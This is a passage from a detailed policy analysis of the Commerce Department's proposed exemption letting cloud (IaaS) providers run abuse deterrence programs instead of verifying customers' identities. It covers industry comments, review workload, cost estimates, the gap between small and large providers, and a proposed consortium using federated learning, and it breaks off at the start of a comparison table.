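Paragraph (e) is more workable because section 7.305 assumes that the provider has an identification program. Commerce could ask for a copy of the program within ten days and request an audit of it. It could also treat a missing certification as a sign of risk, although every exempt provider would lack one. But without assessments, Commerce would have had to supervise exempt providers mainly through their own notices and the threat of revocation.

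The inconsistency over special measures matters less, because the executive order does not allow exemptions from them. Paragraph (a) therefore appears to go beyond the order.

Paragraph (g) adds to the confusion by allowing Commerce to revoke an exemption "to impose special measures". Revocation would be unnecessary if special measures already applied to exempt providers. Commerce may have been concerned that a provider that does not verify its customers might struggle to tell which of them are in a country whose residents Commerce had banned. The provider could rely on billing and IP addresses, but attackers can fake both. Revoking the exemption would force the provider to start verifying identities.

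#### Resellers of an exempt provider

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition asked Commerce to clarify that a provider's exemption would extend to everyone who resold its products. The proposal suggests that it would not extend to foreign resellers. A provider with 40 foreign resellers would still have had to make sure that each one verified its customers, unless the provider obtained a separate finding for that reseller. The drafting is also circular, because section 7.303 requires the provider to report on its resellers under section 7.304, but the provider's own exemption would have released it from section 7.304.

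American resellers count as providers and would have needed their own identification program or exemption. A company that only resold capacity could have adopted the original provider's identification program by agreement, but Commerce included no similar arrangement for deterrence programs. An exempt provider might have had no identification program for resellers to adopt, so exempting one large provider could have created more work for many smaller companies.

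The coalition's request would have solved this problem, but it would also have exempted resellers whose practices Commerce had never examined. Exempting them would be easier to justify where the original provider monitors the servers and can shut them down itself than where only the reseller can tell which customer is responsible for the abuse.

The coalition also wanted confirmation that a deterrence program had to cover only a provider's IaaS products. The proposal already largely sets this limit, because it ties the program to "Accounts" and defines an account as a business relationship for supplying IaaS products.

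#### Reports on AI training

An exempt provider would still have had to report foreign customers who trained certain large AI models. The report would have been due within 15 days and included the customer's name, address, payment details, IP addresses and estimated amount of computation. A provider could therefore have avoided routine identity checks but still needed much of the same information about a few customers. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) noted this limit in its comment. The limit would probably disappear if Commerce revived the rule today, because President Trump has revoked the order that called for the AI reports.

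### Annual notices and revocation

An exemption had no expiry date, but paragraph (f) set conditions for keeping it. The provider had to update its program as threats changed, tell the Secretary about significant changes, and send a notice every year so that Commerce could decide whether the exemption was still justified. The provider also had to make its foreign resellers keep their programs up to date. Commerce did not specify what the annual notice should contain beyond information on updates.

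Under the enforcement rules, Commerce would have treated every statement in an exemption request as continuing until the provider corrected it. If a host's application stated that an employee checked every suspicious burst of trial accounts, and the host later cut that job without notifying Commerce, the statement could have become false. The maximum civil penalty was the greater of $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. A willful violation could lead to a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

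Paragraph (g) allows Commerce to revoke an exemption "at any time". It lists no grounds for revocation and requires no warning. Commerce was more careful elsewhere in the same proposal, as the table shows.

| Commerce's action | Protection for the provider |
|---|---|
| Finding fault with an identification program | Notice of the specific faults and a reasonable time to fix them |
| Imposing a civil penalty | A written explanation, 30 days to object, and a decision within 30 days of the objection |
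| Imposing a special measure | A written public explanation, 180 days to comply, and expiry after a year unless Commerce extends it |
| Revoking an exemption | None stated |

The 180 days come from the text of the proposed rule, while the preamble mentions only 30. Either would have given providers some time to adjust, but a provider that lost its exemption might have had none. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that such a provider would suddenly be breaking the rules because it had no identification program. Commerce could presumably have allowed a transition period, but the proposal did not require one.

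### Objections to the process and the case for discretion

Commenters who liked the idea of an exemption still doubted that companies would invest in one on these terms. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition called its benefits "more illusory than real". CCIA predicted that many companies would choose identification programs instead, because Commerce might refuse or withdraw an exemption arbitrarily. Neither group offered evidence of how many companies would do so, and both had an interest in easier terms. But their main complaints about the procedure describe the proposal accurately.

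#### Waiting for a decision

Commerce set no deadline for its decisions, but it expected to require compliance within a year of publishing a final rule. A provider that applied three months after publication and was refused seven months later would have had two months left to build an identification program. One coalition member estimated that smaller companies would need at least a year of engineering work. CCIA objected to the lack of a grace period after a refusal.

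BSA asked Commerce to set a timeline and to exempt applicants while they waited. The Institute for Security and Technology proposed pausing the one-year period while a provider made a good-faith effort to establish a deterrence program. Either change would have made applying safer, but a provider with no serious program could have submitted a weak application to gain time. Commerce could have reduced this risk by pausing the deadline only for complete applications.

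The US-China Business Council (USCBC 2024) found it unclear whether a company could start with a deterrence program or had to set up an identification program first. An existing provider could apparently have applied for an exemption during the first year. But section 7.304 required a newly established provider to notify Commerce of its identification program before it opened any account for a foreign customer. Unless it already had an exemption, it would have had to build the identification program or turn those customers away.

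#### Standards and appeals

The coalition also asked Commerce which product risks called for a more complex program and what effective arrangements with resellers looked like. The Institute for Security and Technology asked for minimum elements or best practices that Commerce would use to judge applications. CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), sent jointly by several trade associations, urged Commerce to develop more best practices with industry.

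BSA went further and proposed a "self-serve" exemption. Providers that met published standards, such as cybersecurity certifications from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), would qualify without a formal application, and Commerce could check their compliance when it chose. The proposal resembles a safe harbor, which is a stated practice that counts as compliance. Commerce had asked commenters whether safe harbors could form the basis of the exemption.

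BSA's proposal would have removed most of the delay. But general cybersecurity certifications mainly cover how a company protects its own information and systems, and a provider could do that well while still renting servers to attackers. A self-serve exemption would need a standard specifically for addressing abuse by customers, and in 2024 the industry was still working on its best practices.

BSA asked Commerce to give written reasons when it refused or revoked an exemption, and to let the provider appeal or fix the problem. Without an appeal within Commerce, a provider might still have been able to sue. The coalition's comment cites a federal appeals court decision that courts can review how agencies carry out the emergency powers law behind the rule. But a lawsuit is slow and expensive, and a judge would have had few stated criteria for testing Commerce's decision.

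There is a good argument for leaving Commerce some discretion, because attackers change their methods. A provider could satisfy a fixed checklist by looking for outdated red flags, and attackers could learn from it what to avoid. The coalition accepted that deterrence programs must be flexible and evolve, and the Institute for Security and Technology expected best practices to change over time. Commerce might also need to act within days if it learned that a provider had lied in its application or was ignoring a large attack from its servers.

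These reasons support flexible standards and an emergency power to suspend exemptions, but they do not explain why Commerce needed unlimited time to decide an ordinary application, or why it could not give a provider with an outdated program a few months to improve it. Classified evidence against a provider might have limited what Commerce could disclose, but Commerce faced the same problem with special measures and still promised an unclassified written explanation.

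### Commerce's review workload

Commerce may have left out deadlines partly because it did not know how much work it would have. Its proposal puts the total cost to the government at $409,200. The calculation printed beside this figure assumes 500 notifications, with two employees spending an average of ten hours each on every one at $102.30 an hour. That comes to $1,023,000:

500 × 2 × 10 × $102.30 = $1,023,000

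The printed total is correct only if each employee spends four hours on a notification. Commerce may have changed either the hours or the total without updating the other. At four hours each, the work would take 4,000 hours a year, enough for about two full-time employees. At ten hours each, it would take 10,000 hours, enough for nearly five. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition criticized Commerce for planning on two full-time employees, but the calculation refers to two people per notification and does not give the total number of staff.

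Commerce also does not make clear which notifications it was counting. In section 7.306, the term refers to the annual notices from exempt providers. But the same passage of the proposal assumes that 929 companies would update and certify identification programs each year, and someone would have had to read those certifications too. The calculation does not separately include first applications, which would probably take longer to review than annual updates, or the time of the four officials whom the Secretary had to consult. Commerce's estimate of industry's costs also leaves out deterrence programs, because it assumes that every company would verify identities.

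Far more than 500 companies could have applied. The coalition argued that the rule's definition most closely matched a census category with more than 17,000 companies in hosting and data processing. If a tenth of them had applied, and each application had taken two employees ten hours each, Commerce would have needed 34,000 hours. The staff implied by Commerce's ten-hour assumption would have taken more than three years to review the applications, well past the date when providers without an exemption had to start verifying identities.

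## The case for making deterrence programs the main requirement

Several of the trade associations that criticized the terms of the exemption also thought Commerce should make abuse deterrence the main requirement instead of identity checks, which would become a fallback or be dropped.

CCIA urged Commerce to treat deterrence programs as the "primary method" of dealing with foreign attackers. SIIA (2024) wanted Commerce to develop best practices with industry and other agencies, then require providers to adopt them instead of customer identification programs. The Institute for Security and Technology recommended that "the presumption be flipped", which seems to mean making deterrence programs the default.

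### The supporters and their cloud members

The broadest statement of support was a joint letter from CCIA (2024) and ten other associations, including German and Japanese industry groups and the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies share information about attacks. CCIA, SIIA, the US Chamber of Commerce and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition signed the letter and also filed their own comments, so there were fewer independent supporters than documents.

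The Chamber went furthest, recommending in its comment that the government revise or rescind Executive Order 13984 itself (Voci, 2024). This would have been the most direct way to drop identity checks, because the order requires Commerce to propose them. But Commerce could have achieved nearly the same result without a new order by publishing a set of practices and using its exemption power for every provider that followed them.

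BSA argued that best practices improve security more efficiently than collecting customer information does, but it asked Commerce only to narrow the identification program and make the exemption easier to get, not to make deterrence programs the main duty. Microsoft, a BSA member, seems to have wanted something similar. Friedman (2024) reported in *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* that the company's filing of 29 April 2024 asked Commerce to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" and minimize the data that providers had to collect. This request for a smaller identification program does not establish that Microsoft wanted to replace identification altogether, although in 2021 Microsoft and Google Cloud had asked Commerce to retreat from the whole idea because, as Friedman reported, they believed their existing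 measures already met the government's objectives.

Amazon Web Services also objected to the 2024 proposal, arguing that the rule would divert resources from effective work against abuse and could drive customers to foreign providers or less secure on-premises servers (Friedman, 2024, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*).

The associations' members include some of the largest cloud companies. BSA lists Microsoft, Oracle and IBM. CCIA says its members include major American IaaS providers and cites an industry ranking of Google Cloud as evidence of their security record. The Chamber mentions global cloud companies without naming them. All of these companies would have had to pay for identity checks, which is a reason for caution about their cost predictions. However, the Internet Infrastructure Coalition says most of its members are small or medium-sized, so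 the preference for deterrence programs was not limited to large companies.

### Why watching accounts might work better than checking documents

Supporters begin by arguing that attackers can easily obtain a convincing identity. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, lists stolen payment details, networks of shell companies and verified accounts bought on underground markets. The US-China Business Council (USCBC) added that attackers can often supply valid company documents.

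The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that Commerce's rule required verification only for foreign customers, so a foreign attacker could avoid the extra scrutiny by paying an American to open the account, or by inventing an American and signing up through a US internet address. A provider that was fooled might also trust the account more than it should.

Even a perfect identity check at sign-up would not establish who controls the account later. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* describes a robust criminal market in stolen cloud logins, often for dormant accounts. Suppose a provider verifies an honest customer in January, the customer stops using the account in March, and an attacker buys the login in June. The identity record still names the customer, but the attacker now controls the account. A provider that monitors dormant accounts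 could notice when this one starts 20 servers from a new location. Kelly and Saade therefore recommend managing risk over an account's whole life. The need to do so is the strongest part of the case for deterrence programs.

Monitoring can also improve with use. When a provider confirms that an account is abusive, it can combine the sign-up details, payment method and later activity into a profile and search for similar accounts. Kelly and Saade note that false alarms are useful too, because they help a detection system recognize innocent activity. An attacker can buy a new name in one purchase but may find it harder to change every habit that links their accounts.

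However, monitoring has to detect an attack while the account is still in use. Voci cites the security company CrowdStrike, which found that attackers in 2023 took an average of 62 minutes, and in the fastest case about two, to move from the first machine they broke into to others on the victim's network. Voci adds that attackers quickly abandon infrastructure even when detection is possible. The Chamber used these points against identity checks, but they are at least as much of a problem for monitoring, because an identity check takes place before the server starts.

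Providers may also see less of their customers' activity than the argument requires. BSA and USCBC said this is partly because contracts and privacy commitments prevent providers from looking at what customers run. CCIA said that leading providers use "blackbox monitoring" from outside the server, which can reveal a server that scans thousands of other networks but is less likely to reveal one that relays a few commands a day.

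#### The cost argument

The associations also argued that money spent on checking documents would not be available for detection. SIIA estimated the amount by starting with American banks, which it said spent $25 billion on "know your customer" compliance in 2019, or about 5.2% of their revenue. It applied the same percentage to American IaaS revenue of $48.6 billion:

0.052 × $48.6 billion ≈ $2.5 billion a year

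The 5.2% figure is probably too high. Kelly and Saade explain that "know your customer" work at a bank covers identifying clients when they open an account and continuing to check how they behave. The figure therefore includes work that resembles a deterrence program. Elsewhere in the same comment, SIIA itself warned Commerce against easy comparisons between banking and cloud services.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition compared Commerce's assumption that each check would take 20 minutes and cost $39 with a 2022 survey of global banks, which put the cost of a review at between $500 and $4,500. The true figure probably lies between these estimates, because a bank examining a multinational client has much more to do than a host checking someone who wants a $10 server. Neither estimate shows how much a provider would cut from its detection budget, since it might raise prices or accept lower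 profits instead. CCIA predicted that providers would stop offering free services, such as protection against attacks that flood a website with traffic.

Deterrence programs also cost money, and their supporters disagreed about how much. SIIA expected them to be less burdensome than identification, while the coalition thought the program Commerce had drafted would probably be more burdensome. SIIA's claim is hard to test because government and industry had yet to write the program it described.

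#### Moving to foreign providers

SIIA predicted that identity checks would almost certainly encourage attackers to use foreign providers, which might have less experience detecting abuse and be less willing to help American investigators. But SIIA also argued that attackers could easily evade the checks. If evasion were easy for everyone, few attackers would have a reason to leave American providers. More likely, skilled attackers would stay under false names and some of the others would move abroad.

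The executive order aimed to keep foreign attackers off American infrastructure, so it would partly succeed if the less skilled ones left. Victims would still fare poorly if the attacks continued from somewhere else. Effective monitoring would also push attackers elsewhere, because they would keep losing their American accounts.

The stronger international argument is that a deterrence program can apply the same rules to honest American and German customers, whereas Commerce's identification program singled out foreigners. CCIA warned in a joint letter that foreign customers might suspect American providers of collecting personal information for the police, and that this could endanger the agreement under which companies transfer personal data from the European Union to the United States.

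Not everyone accepted that the government had to choose between identification and deterrence programs. CSET (2024), a research center at Georgetown University, acknowledged that identification would not prevent all misuse but considered it an important first step. A document check could stop careless attackers at sign-up, and monitoring could catch some of those who got through. The supporters' answer depends on cost, because the two methods compete only if providers cannot afford to do both well.

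### The changes commenters requested

The supporters agreed on the general direction but asked for quite different rules.

| Commenter | Identity checks | Deterrence programs | AI training reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCIA | Shift the focus away from them | Make them the primary method | Objected to the detailed requirements |
| CCIA joint letter | Reconsider them and give them less emphasis | Strengthen the exemption and develop more best practices | Separate rule, limited to countries of concern |
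| Voci, for the Chamber | Eliminate them, or narrow them and vary them by size and risk | Exempt any provider whose program follows agreed practices | Separate rule with a threshold for computing power |
| SIIA | Replace them | Require practices developed by agencies and industry | Separate rule that excludes minor adjustments to existing models |
| BSA | Keep them, but narrower | Exempt providers that meet recognized standards, without an application | Separate rule under which foreign customers report themselves |
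| Internet Infrastructure Coalition | Delay them, or add broad safe harbors | Develop and evaluate practices before issuing a rule | Wait for technical standards, then rely on customers' statements |
| USCBC | Do not impose them | Develop practices with industry, then allow public comment and time to comply | Revise them to fit existing laws and contracts |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Make them the fallback | Make them the default, with minimum elements | No specific request |

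The Chamber's list of technologies, like the general certifications behind BSA's self-serve exemption, has little to do with abuse by customers. Voci wanted best practices to align with federal agency requirements, including software that monitors individual machines for intrusions, systems that recheck every request for access, and better management of activity logs. These tools mostly protect an organization from intruders. Of the three, logs would probably help most when the attacker is a paying customer.

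#### Safe harbors for identification

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition asked for safe harbors within the identification program in case Commerce kept it. Any provider could have used them if its policies or contracts let it suspend customers for illegal activity. Services designed, marketed and priced for individuals and smaller businesses would have needed no identification program. For other services, the provider could have treated a customer as American based on a US internet address, a US billing address or the customer's own statement.

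These rules would have made compliance cheap, but they would also have allowed the trick that the Institute for Security and Technology warned about, in which an attacker uses a US address to sign up as an American. The exemption for mass-market services would have covered the cheap virtual servers that Spamhaus found abusive customers prefer. A contract that permits suspension does not detect abuse, so a provider could have qualified without either verifying identities or running a serious deterrence program.

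BSA proposed more modest changes. It wanted providers to open accounts while still verifying the customer, and to keep records for at most 90 days after the account closed or was last used, instead of two years. The first change would spare honest customers a wait but let an attacker use a server for a few hours and disappear. The second would leave less personal data for thieves to steal, but investigators who traced an attack to an account four months after it closed might find no identity record.

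#### Deadlines and appeals

The Chamber asked for the longest transition. A provider would have no identification duty while Commerce considered its application or appeal, and would then have at least two years to set up an identification program. If Commerce took ten months to refuse an application and six more to reject the appeal, the provider could go 40 months without verifying a customer, which would give providers with weak programs a reason to apply.

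The Chamber's requests on revocation were better justified. It wanted Commerce to explain in writing, with evidence, how a program had failed, and to let the provider correct the problem before having to verify identities. This would protect providers that had invested in a program without giving more time to those that never had.

#### Separating the AI provisions

Most of the associations wanted Commerce to deal with AI training reports in a separate rule. SIIA argued that industry and government had discussed abuse of cloud services at length but had done much less work on AI training. BSA and the Chamber also objected that the reports appeared to conflict with the Stored Communications Act, which generally bars providers from giving the government customer records without a subpoena, court order or warrant.

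The Chamber suggested limiting reports to foreign customers who used a set amount of computing power on advanced chips within a set period, such as 10^26 calculations in three months. The time limit would exclude a customer that reached that amount only after years of ordinary work. BSA suggested the same number of calculations and proposed that customers report directly to the government, with providers checking that they had done so.

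CSET's *Comment on BIS Request for Comment* also recommended holding back the AI provisions, but the reason was to let Commerce proceed with customer identification first. A request to separate the two therefore did not imply a preference for deterrence programs. The request also matters little now, because the order behind the AI reports no longer applies.

### The Institute for Security and Technology's proposed consortium

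The Institute for Security and Technology produced the most developed plan for replacing identity checks, working with the Cyber Threat Alliance on a year-long study of how providers could cooperate against abuse. The institute's 2024 comment gave the study's first conclusions, and Kelly and Saade's report followed on 27 February 2025, according to the institute's *Infrastructure-as-a-Service* page.

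Kelly and Saade convened a working group of mostly people from IaaS providers, whom they did not name, and an expert on how financial companies check their customers. The group heard presentations from other specialists and met once with government officials who knew how attackers operate. Kelly and Saade then did their own reading and consulted outside experts on detecting unusual behavior. They did not test how identification compares with monitoring or publish abuse figures from the participants. They found that providers, given certain assurances, would prefer to spend money on detection, which is good evidence of what providers wanted but weak evidence of what works. Microsoft's funding is another reason for caution.

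#### Members and stages

Under the plan, the consortium would start with American providers of all sizes, then admit reputable foreign providers and later prominent cybersecurity companies. The institute hoped foreign providers would join voluntarily, leaving attackers with fewer providers to use. Security companies would add information about attacks that don't use rented servers, such as those routed through hijacked home routers. Identity checks and monitoring by a single cloud provider can do little about these attacks.

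Kelly and Saade advised against making government agencies standing members of the consortium. Customers might see it as a surveillance program, and courts might treat a provider that shared customer data as an agent of the government, which would raise constitutional questions. Agencies and members would instead exchange reports of abuse through agreed channels and hold joint briefings.

The plan has three stages:

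1. Interested providers form a working group, exchange warning signs informally and share advice on setting up deterrence programs.
2. They test technology, set up groups on law, standards and engineering, and choose an organization to host the consortium.
3. They launch the consortium, connect their detection systems and arrange regular contact with government agencies.

Kelly and Saade preferred an existing organization as host because it could start faster. They considered two government-run centers for sharing information about cyberattacks, one at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and one at the National Security Agency, but judged that neither was doing this work with cloud providers in general.

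#### Learning from abuse without pooling customer data

For the third stage, Kelly and Saade recommended federated learning, which lets several organizations train one AI model without pooling their data. Each member downloads the same model, trains it on its own records and sends back only the changes to the model's internal numbers. A central server combines the changes and distributes the improved model.

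For example, suppose one number in the model represents how suspicious it is when several accounts share a login key, and that it starts at 0.30. Provider A trains the model on 900 past cases and lowers the number to 0.20. Provider B has only 100 cases, but shared keys were a strong sign of abuse in them, so its number rises to 0.60. If the server weights each result by the number of cases, the new value is:

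(900 × 0.20 + 100 × 0.60) ÷ 1,000 = 0.24

Both providers now use 0.24, and neither has seen the other's customer records. But B's discovery barely affects that number because A had more data. Kelly and Saade left open whether a member's influence should depend on its size or on the value of its data.

The model changes that members share can reveal something about the underlying records. Members could add random noise to hide individual details, though this would reduce accuracy somewhat, or encrypt the changes so that the server can combine them without reading them. A harder problem is that an attacker who got into the consortium could train its copy on false data and cause every member's model to miss certain kinds of abuse.

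Kelly and Saade cite an experiment in which federated learning improved participants' detection of malicious web addresses by an average of 8 to 15 percent, and by as much as 27 percent in some cases. This is encouraging, but a web address looks the same to every company, while cloud providers record account behavior in different formats. They would have to agree on a common format before using the method, and the report includes no trial of it on cloud abuse.

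#### How long it would take

Kelly and Saade repeated the institute's request to pause the one-year deadline, but did not estimate how long the pause should last or give dates for the three stages. This is a serious omission for a plan meant to replace a requirement with a fixed deadline.

It is unclear whether any providers have begun even the first stage. Since Commerce never finished the rule, joining would not earn them an exemption, although they could still benefit from each other's information about attackers.

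### Judging providers on programs they design

The main weakness of the case is that Commerce would be judging providers on programs they had largely designed themselves, without an agreed measure of success. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition effectively conceded that there was no such measure when it asked Commerce to work with industry on ways to evaluate existing programs. CCIA and the joint letter stressed that many of their members already follow best practices. If so, requiring those practices would change little at these companies, and some of the abuse that worried the government presumably occurred despite those practices.

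Several providers wrote the first draft of Kelly and Saade's list of best practices before the study began. The list calls for each company to set metrics for reducing abuse and measure its performance continually, but it does not specify which metrics. The number of accounts closed for abuse is an obvious choice, but it can be misleading.

Suppose two hosts each have 100 attackers among their customers. Host A finds and closes 80 of the accounts, while Host B finds only 20. On a count of closures, B appears to have less abuse. A better test would compare each host's closures with reports from outsiders. If security researchers independently identify 20 abusive accounts at each host, and A had already closed 16 of its 20 while B had closed 4, their detection rates are roughly 80% and 20%. Attackers who hide well from the host probably hide well from researchers too, which would make both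 rates too high. But the test would still give Commerce a figure that a provider could not produce just by writing a longer policy.

Supporters can reply that identity checks have no measure of success either. A provider could verify every foreign customer without knowing whether attacks had fallen. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that Commerce had no reliable data on which cloud products attackers used, how much harm they did or how far identification would reduce it. The coalition was right to object, but supporters would need the same data to prove that deterrence programs work better. In 2023 a presidential advisory committee also favored developing best practices first, but this outside endorsement does not supply the missing data.

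Supporters reply more convincingly that providers need not write the standards alone. The Chamber wanted several agencies, including the Justice Department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to develop them with industry and revise them as threats changed. SIIA made a similar proposal. Government involvement would largely answer the complaint that companies were judging their own work, if agencies could also examine results. They would need to do so because a provider could follow every listed practice while attackers continued to use its servers.

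The reply is more convincing if providers face a consequence when their programs fail. Under the institute's plan, a provider whose deterrence effort fell short would have a year to set up an identification program, which would give it a reason to make deterrence work. SIIA wanted to replace identification altogether but proposed no consequence for a provider that adopted the required practices and still failed to reduce abuse.

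## Whether the exemption favored large providers over small ones

Section 7.306 applied the same rules to every provider, but providers differ greatly in how much they can spend on a deterrence program and how much an exemption would save them. The exemption would probably have been worth most to companies that already had staff and software for detecting abuse and that signed up many foreign customers. Most of these companies are large. No provider ever applied, so the only evidence is Commerce's economic analysis, the public comments, and inferences about costs from the section's text.

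### Why Commerce refused to exclude small firms

The Regulatory Flexibility Act requires US agencies to consider how a proposed rule would affect small businesses and whether a less costly alternative would work. In its analysis under that law, the Department of Commerce considered three options. It ruled out issuing no rule because the executive orders required one. It rejected excluding small firms, arguing that attackers could use unregulated services to attack "the entire network". It preferred the proposed rule, which covered every provider but offered the exemption to reduce costs. Each provider could decide whether a customer identification program or an abuse deterrence program would be less of a burden.

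Commerce had a good reason to keep small firms in the rule. If it had excluded hosts with fewer than 50 employees, an attacker turned away by a large cloud could have moved to a smaller one, and abuse might have concentrated at the hosts least able to deal with it. That reason justifies giving small firms some duties, but not necessarily the same duties as large ones. Commerce's list of alternatives included no intermediate option, such as later deadlines for small firms, shorter reports or fewer requirements for low-risk products.

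Commerce expected the exemption to suit small firms partly because a consortium would help them and partly because programs could vary with a provider's size. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because although paragraph (b) requires a program to be appropriate to the provider's size and complexity as well as its products, the corresponding factor for the Secretary's decision in paragraph (e) mentions only the products. The factor on robustness does not mention size either.

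Under paragraph (b), a three-person company selling cheap virtual servers worldwide with instant sign-up could have run a simple abuse deterrence program because it was small. The Secretary could still have found the program too simple because the product was risky. Identification programs could also vary with size, but they had a fixed minimum of information and checks. A small host would therefore have had to choose between a minimum it could read in advance and a flexible standard it would have to guess.

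### What commenters said about small providers

None of the comments read argued that the exemption itself favored large providers over small ones. Most came from trade associations and research groups, and searches found none filed by a small host in its own name. Commerce received nearly 500 comments, so someone may well have made the argument.

Commenters often raised the burden on small firms, but usually when discussing identity checks. SIIA expected the cost of identification to be "particularly acute" for small and medium-sized companies, which are less likely to have large legal or compliance teams. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition thought large companies might eventually work out how to comply, at great expense, while smaller ones would face more difficulty and legal risk. These complaints support relief from identification, but they don't show that the exemption Commerce offered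 was harder for small firms to obtain.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce came closest to arguing that the exemption favored large providers. In the Chamber's letter, Voci (2024) noted that a provider might have to build an identification program and a deterrence program at the same time while awaiting a decision, and could envision small businesses being "especially challenged" by the cost of both. The complaint was about the exemption process, and the Chamber's remedy was to suspend the identification duty for all applicants, including the largest.

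The Internet Infrastructure Coalition predicted that deterrence programs would be more burdensome than identifying customers. It did not limit this prediction to small providers, but most of its members are small or medium-sized, so the prediction is some evidence of how smaller companies saw the choice.

Other groups had different concerns. CCIA's (2024) complaint about arbitrary refusals and revocations applies to providers of any size. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* cites section 7.306 in an objection about the personal liability of senior managers. NetChoice (2024), a trade association for online businesses, called identity checks "hugely burdensome" but discussed neither the exemption nor small providers. Its complaint about Microsoft was that the federal government relies too heavily on the company's products.

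A search found no letter on the cloud rule from the SBA Office of Advocacy, an independent federal office that represents small businesses before other agencies. The office would have been an obvious source for the argument that the exemption favored large providers, and in July 2024 it commented on a similar identification rule for investment advisers (SBA Office of Advocacy, 2024).

The associations may have had little reason to set small providers against large ones, because several of them represent both. Large providers also had a lot to lose from identity checks, so large and small companies could agree, without asking who would benefit most, that the exemption should be easier to get.

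### Commerce's estimate of the cost of identity checks

The Department of Commerce estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The lower figure covers a core group of American IaaS providers. The upper figure adds all 1,812 telecommunications resellers that the Census Bureau counted in 2020. About 99% of these resellers are small businesses, but Commerce acknowledged that most of them probably do not resell cloud services. It also judged that four large providers dominate the IaaS market and that the number of small ones was hard to determine.

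This method probably missed many of the small firms that the rule would have covered. An independent hosting company that owns its servers is not a telecommunications reseller and is unlikely to be among the 25 core providers. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition's preferred census category has more than 17,000 firms, though many of them may not sell IaaS either.

Commerce estimated the total cost to industry at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide because the high estimate has about 92 times as many firms paying for a program, at nearly seven times the cost per firm. Commerce spread one-time costs over ten years using a discount rate, which adjusts for money being worth more now than later. It used a rate of 3% for the low figure and 7% for the high one, but this inconsistency makes little difference, since the low figure at 7% would be $276,633.

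The table shows the estimates for one firm with no foreign resellers.

| Task | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the rule, once | $1,806 | $1,806 |
| Developing an identification program, once | $9,440 | $9,440 |
| Checking new customers, yearly | $3,894 for 100 customers | $38,940 for 1,000 customers |
| Updating the program, yearly | $4,872 | $39,624 |
| Certifying it to Commerce, yearly | $1,729 | $3,617 |
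| Total if every task fell in the first year | $21,741 | $93,427 |
| Total in each later year | $10,495 | $82,181 |

Commerce based its figure of $39 for a 20-minute check on a manager's hourly cost of $118. A firm with foreign resellers would also spend $15,730 once to explain the rule to them, and between $4,084 and $11,000 a year to process reports.

At the high-end cost per firm, 17,000 firms would spend about $1.6 billion a year, which is much closer to SIIA's bank-based estimate of $2.5 billion than to Commerce's total. Much of the disagreement is therefore over how many firms the rule would have covered.

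These figures are little help in comparing large and small providers, because Commerce did not vary the costs by size. Its low estimate covers the core cloud providers, each checking only 100 new customers a year, while nearly all the firms in its high estimate are small resellers, each checking 1,000. The largest US clouds presumably sign up far more foreign customers than a small phone reseller does. Commerce also left out the cost of collecting information from existing customers, although it wrote in the rule's preamble that it expects providers to do so.

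#### The coalition's $1 million estimate

One member of the Internet Infrastructure Coalition expected smaller companies to need at least a year of engineering work for an identification program. It put the program's cost at more than $1 million, over 100 times Commerce's figure of $9,440.

The two estimates cover different work. Commerce counted 80 hours of a manager's time for designing the program, but no engineers, software or outside services. The coalition pointed out that most sign-up systems collect only what a company needs for payments and invoices, and were not built to examine identity documents or compare them with live photographs. A company would have to hire an identity verification service, connect it to its sign-up process and set up secure storage for the records.

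Commerce's figure is almost certainly too low for a host that would need all of this. But the coalition did not name the member, define "smaller" or break down the $1 million. At Commerce's rate of $118 an hour, one person working full-time for a year would cost about $245,000, so $1 million would mean a team of about four or large purchases. A host with a simple sign-up page might be able to buy a ready-made service for much less.

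Whatever the true figure, a set-up cost is a greater burden for a small provider. Suppose a small host signs up 500 new foreign customers a year and a large cloud provider signs up one million. If each spent $1 million on set-up, the cost over ten years would be $200 per customer for the small host and 10 cents for the large provider. If a customer rents a server for $10 a month, $200 is 20 months of revenue.

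### What a deterrence program might have cost

Commerce estimated the costs of identification programs only, though in the same analysis it presented the exemption as a way to save money. A small business therefore could not use the estimates to tell which option was cheaper, and Commerce had no figures of its own to show that the exemption would help.

Commerce's hourly rate and its figure of $39 per check allow a rough comparison, though the staffing figures below are hypothetical. A small host with 500 new foreign customers a year would need to hire a half-time employee to look for abuse. A large cloud provider with one million new foreign customers a year would add 20 full-time employees to an existing team.

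| | Small host | Large cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly identification cost avoided | $26,100 | $39.0 million |
| Yearly cost of extra abuse staff | $122,700 | $4.9 million |
| Yearly effect of the exemption | Costs $96,600 more | Saves $34.1 million |

The avoided cost includes updating and certifying the identification program, using the low estimate for the host and the high estimate for the cloud. The host would need about 3,000 new foreign customers a year before the exemption saved enough to pay for its new employee. The total cost of identity checks rises with every foreign customer, but a small provider needs a minimum amount of monitoring no matter how few customers it has.

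A large cloud could probably automate most checks. If each check cost $1 instead of $39, the exemption would save the cloud only about $1 million a year, not enough to justify hiring 20 people. The exemption would still save money if the cloud's existing team could satisfy Commerce, because the extra cost would then be close to zero.

The small host's result also changes if it already has someone handling abuse. If it needs only 100 more hours a year to document the program, update it and send Commerce the annual notice, that work would cost $11,800, and the exemption would save about $14,300 a year. The result therefore depends mostly on how much of the work a provider already does.

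Voci offers some evidence that small providers do less to deter abuse. According to the Chamber's letter, they often cannot afford tools for preventing fraud and hijacked accounts or for analyzing logs, and may lack staff who can run them. The Chamber was arguing for support for small businesses and gave no figures, but the claim is plausible. If it is right, qualifying for the exemption would have been most expensive for the providers with the weakest defenses. Those providers would probably have chosen identity checks or run a poor deterrence program.

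### How a large cloud and a small host compare

Cost is only part of the difference. The table shows how a typical large cloud and a typical small host would probably have approached an application.

| | Large cloud | Small host | Likely advantage |
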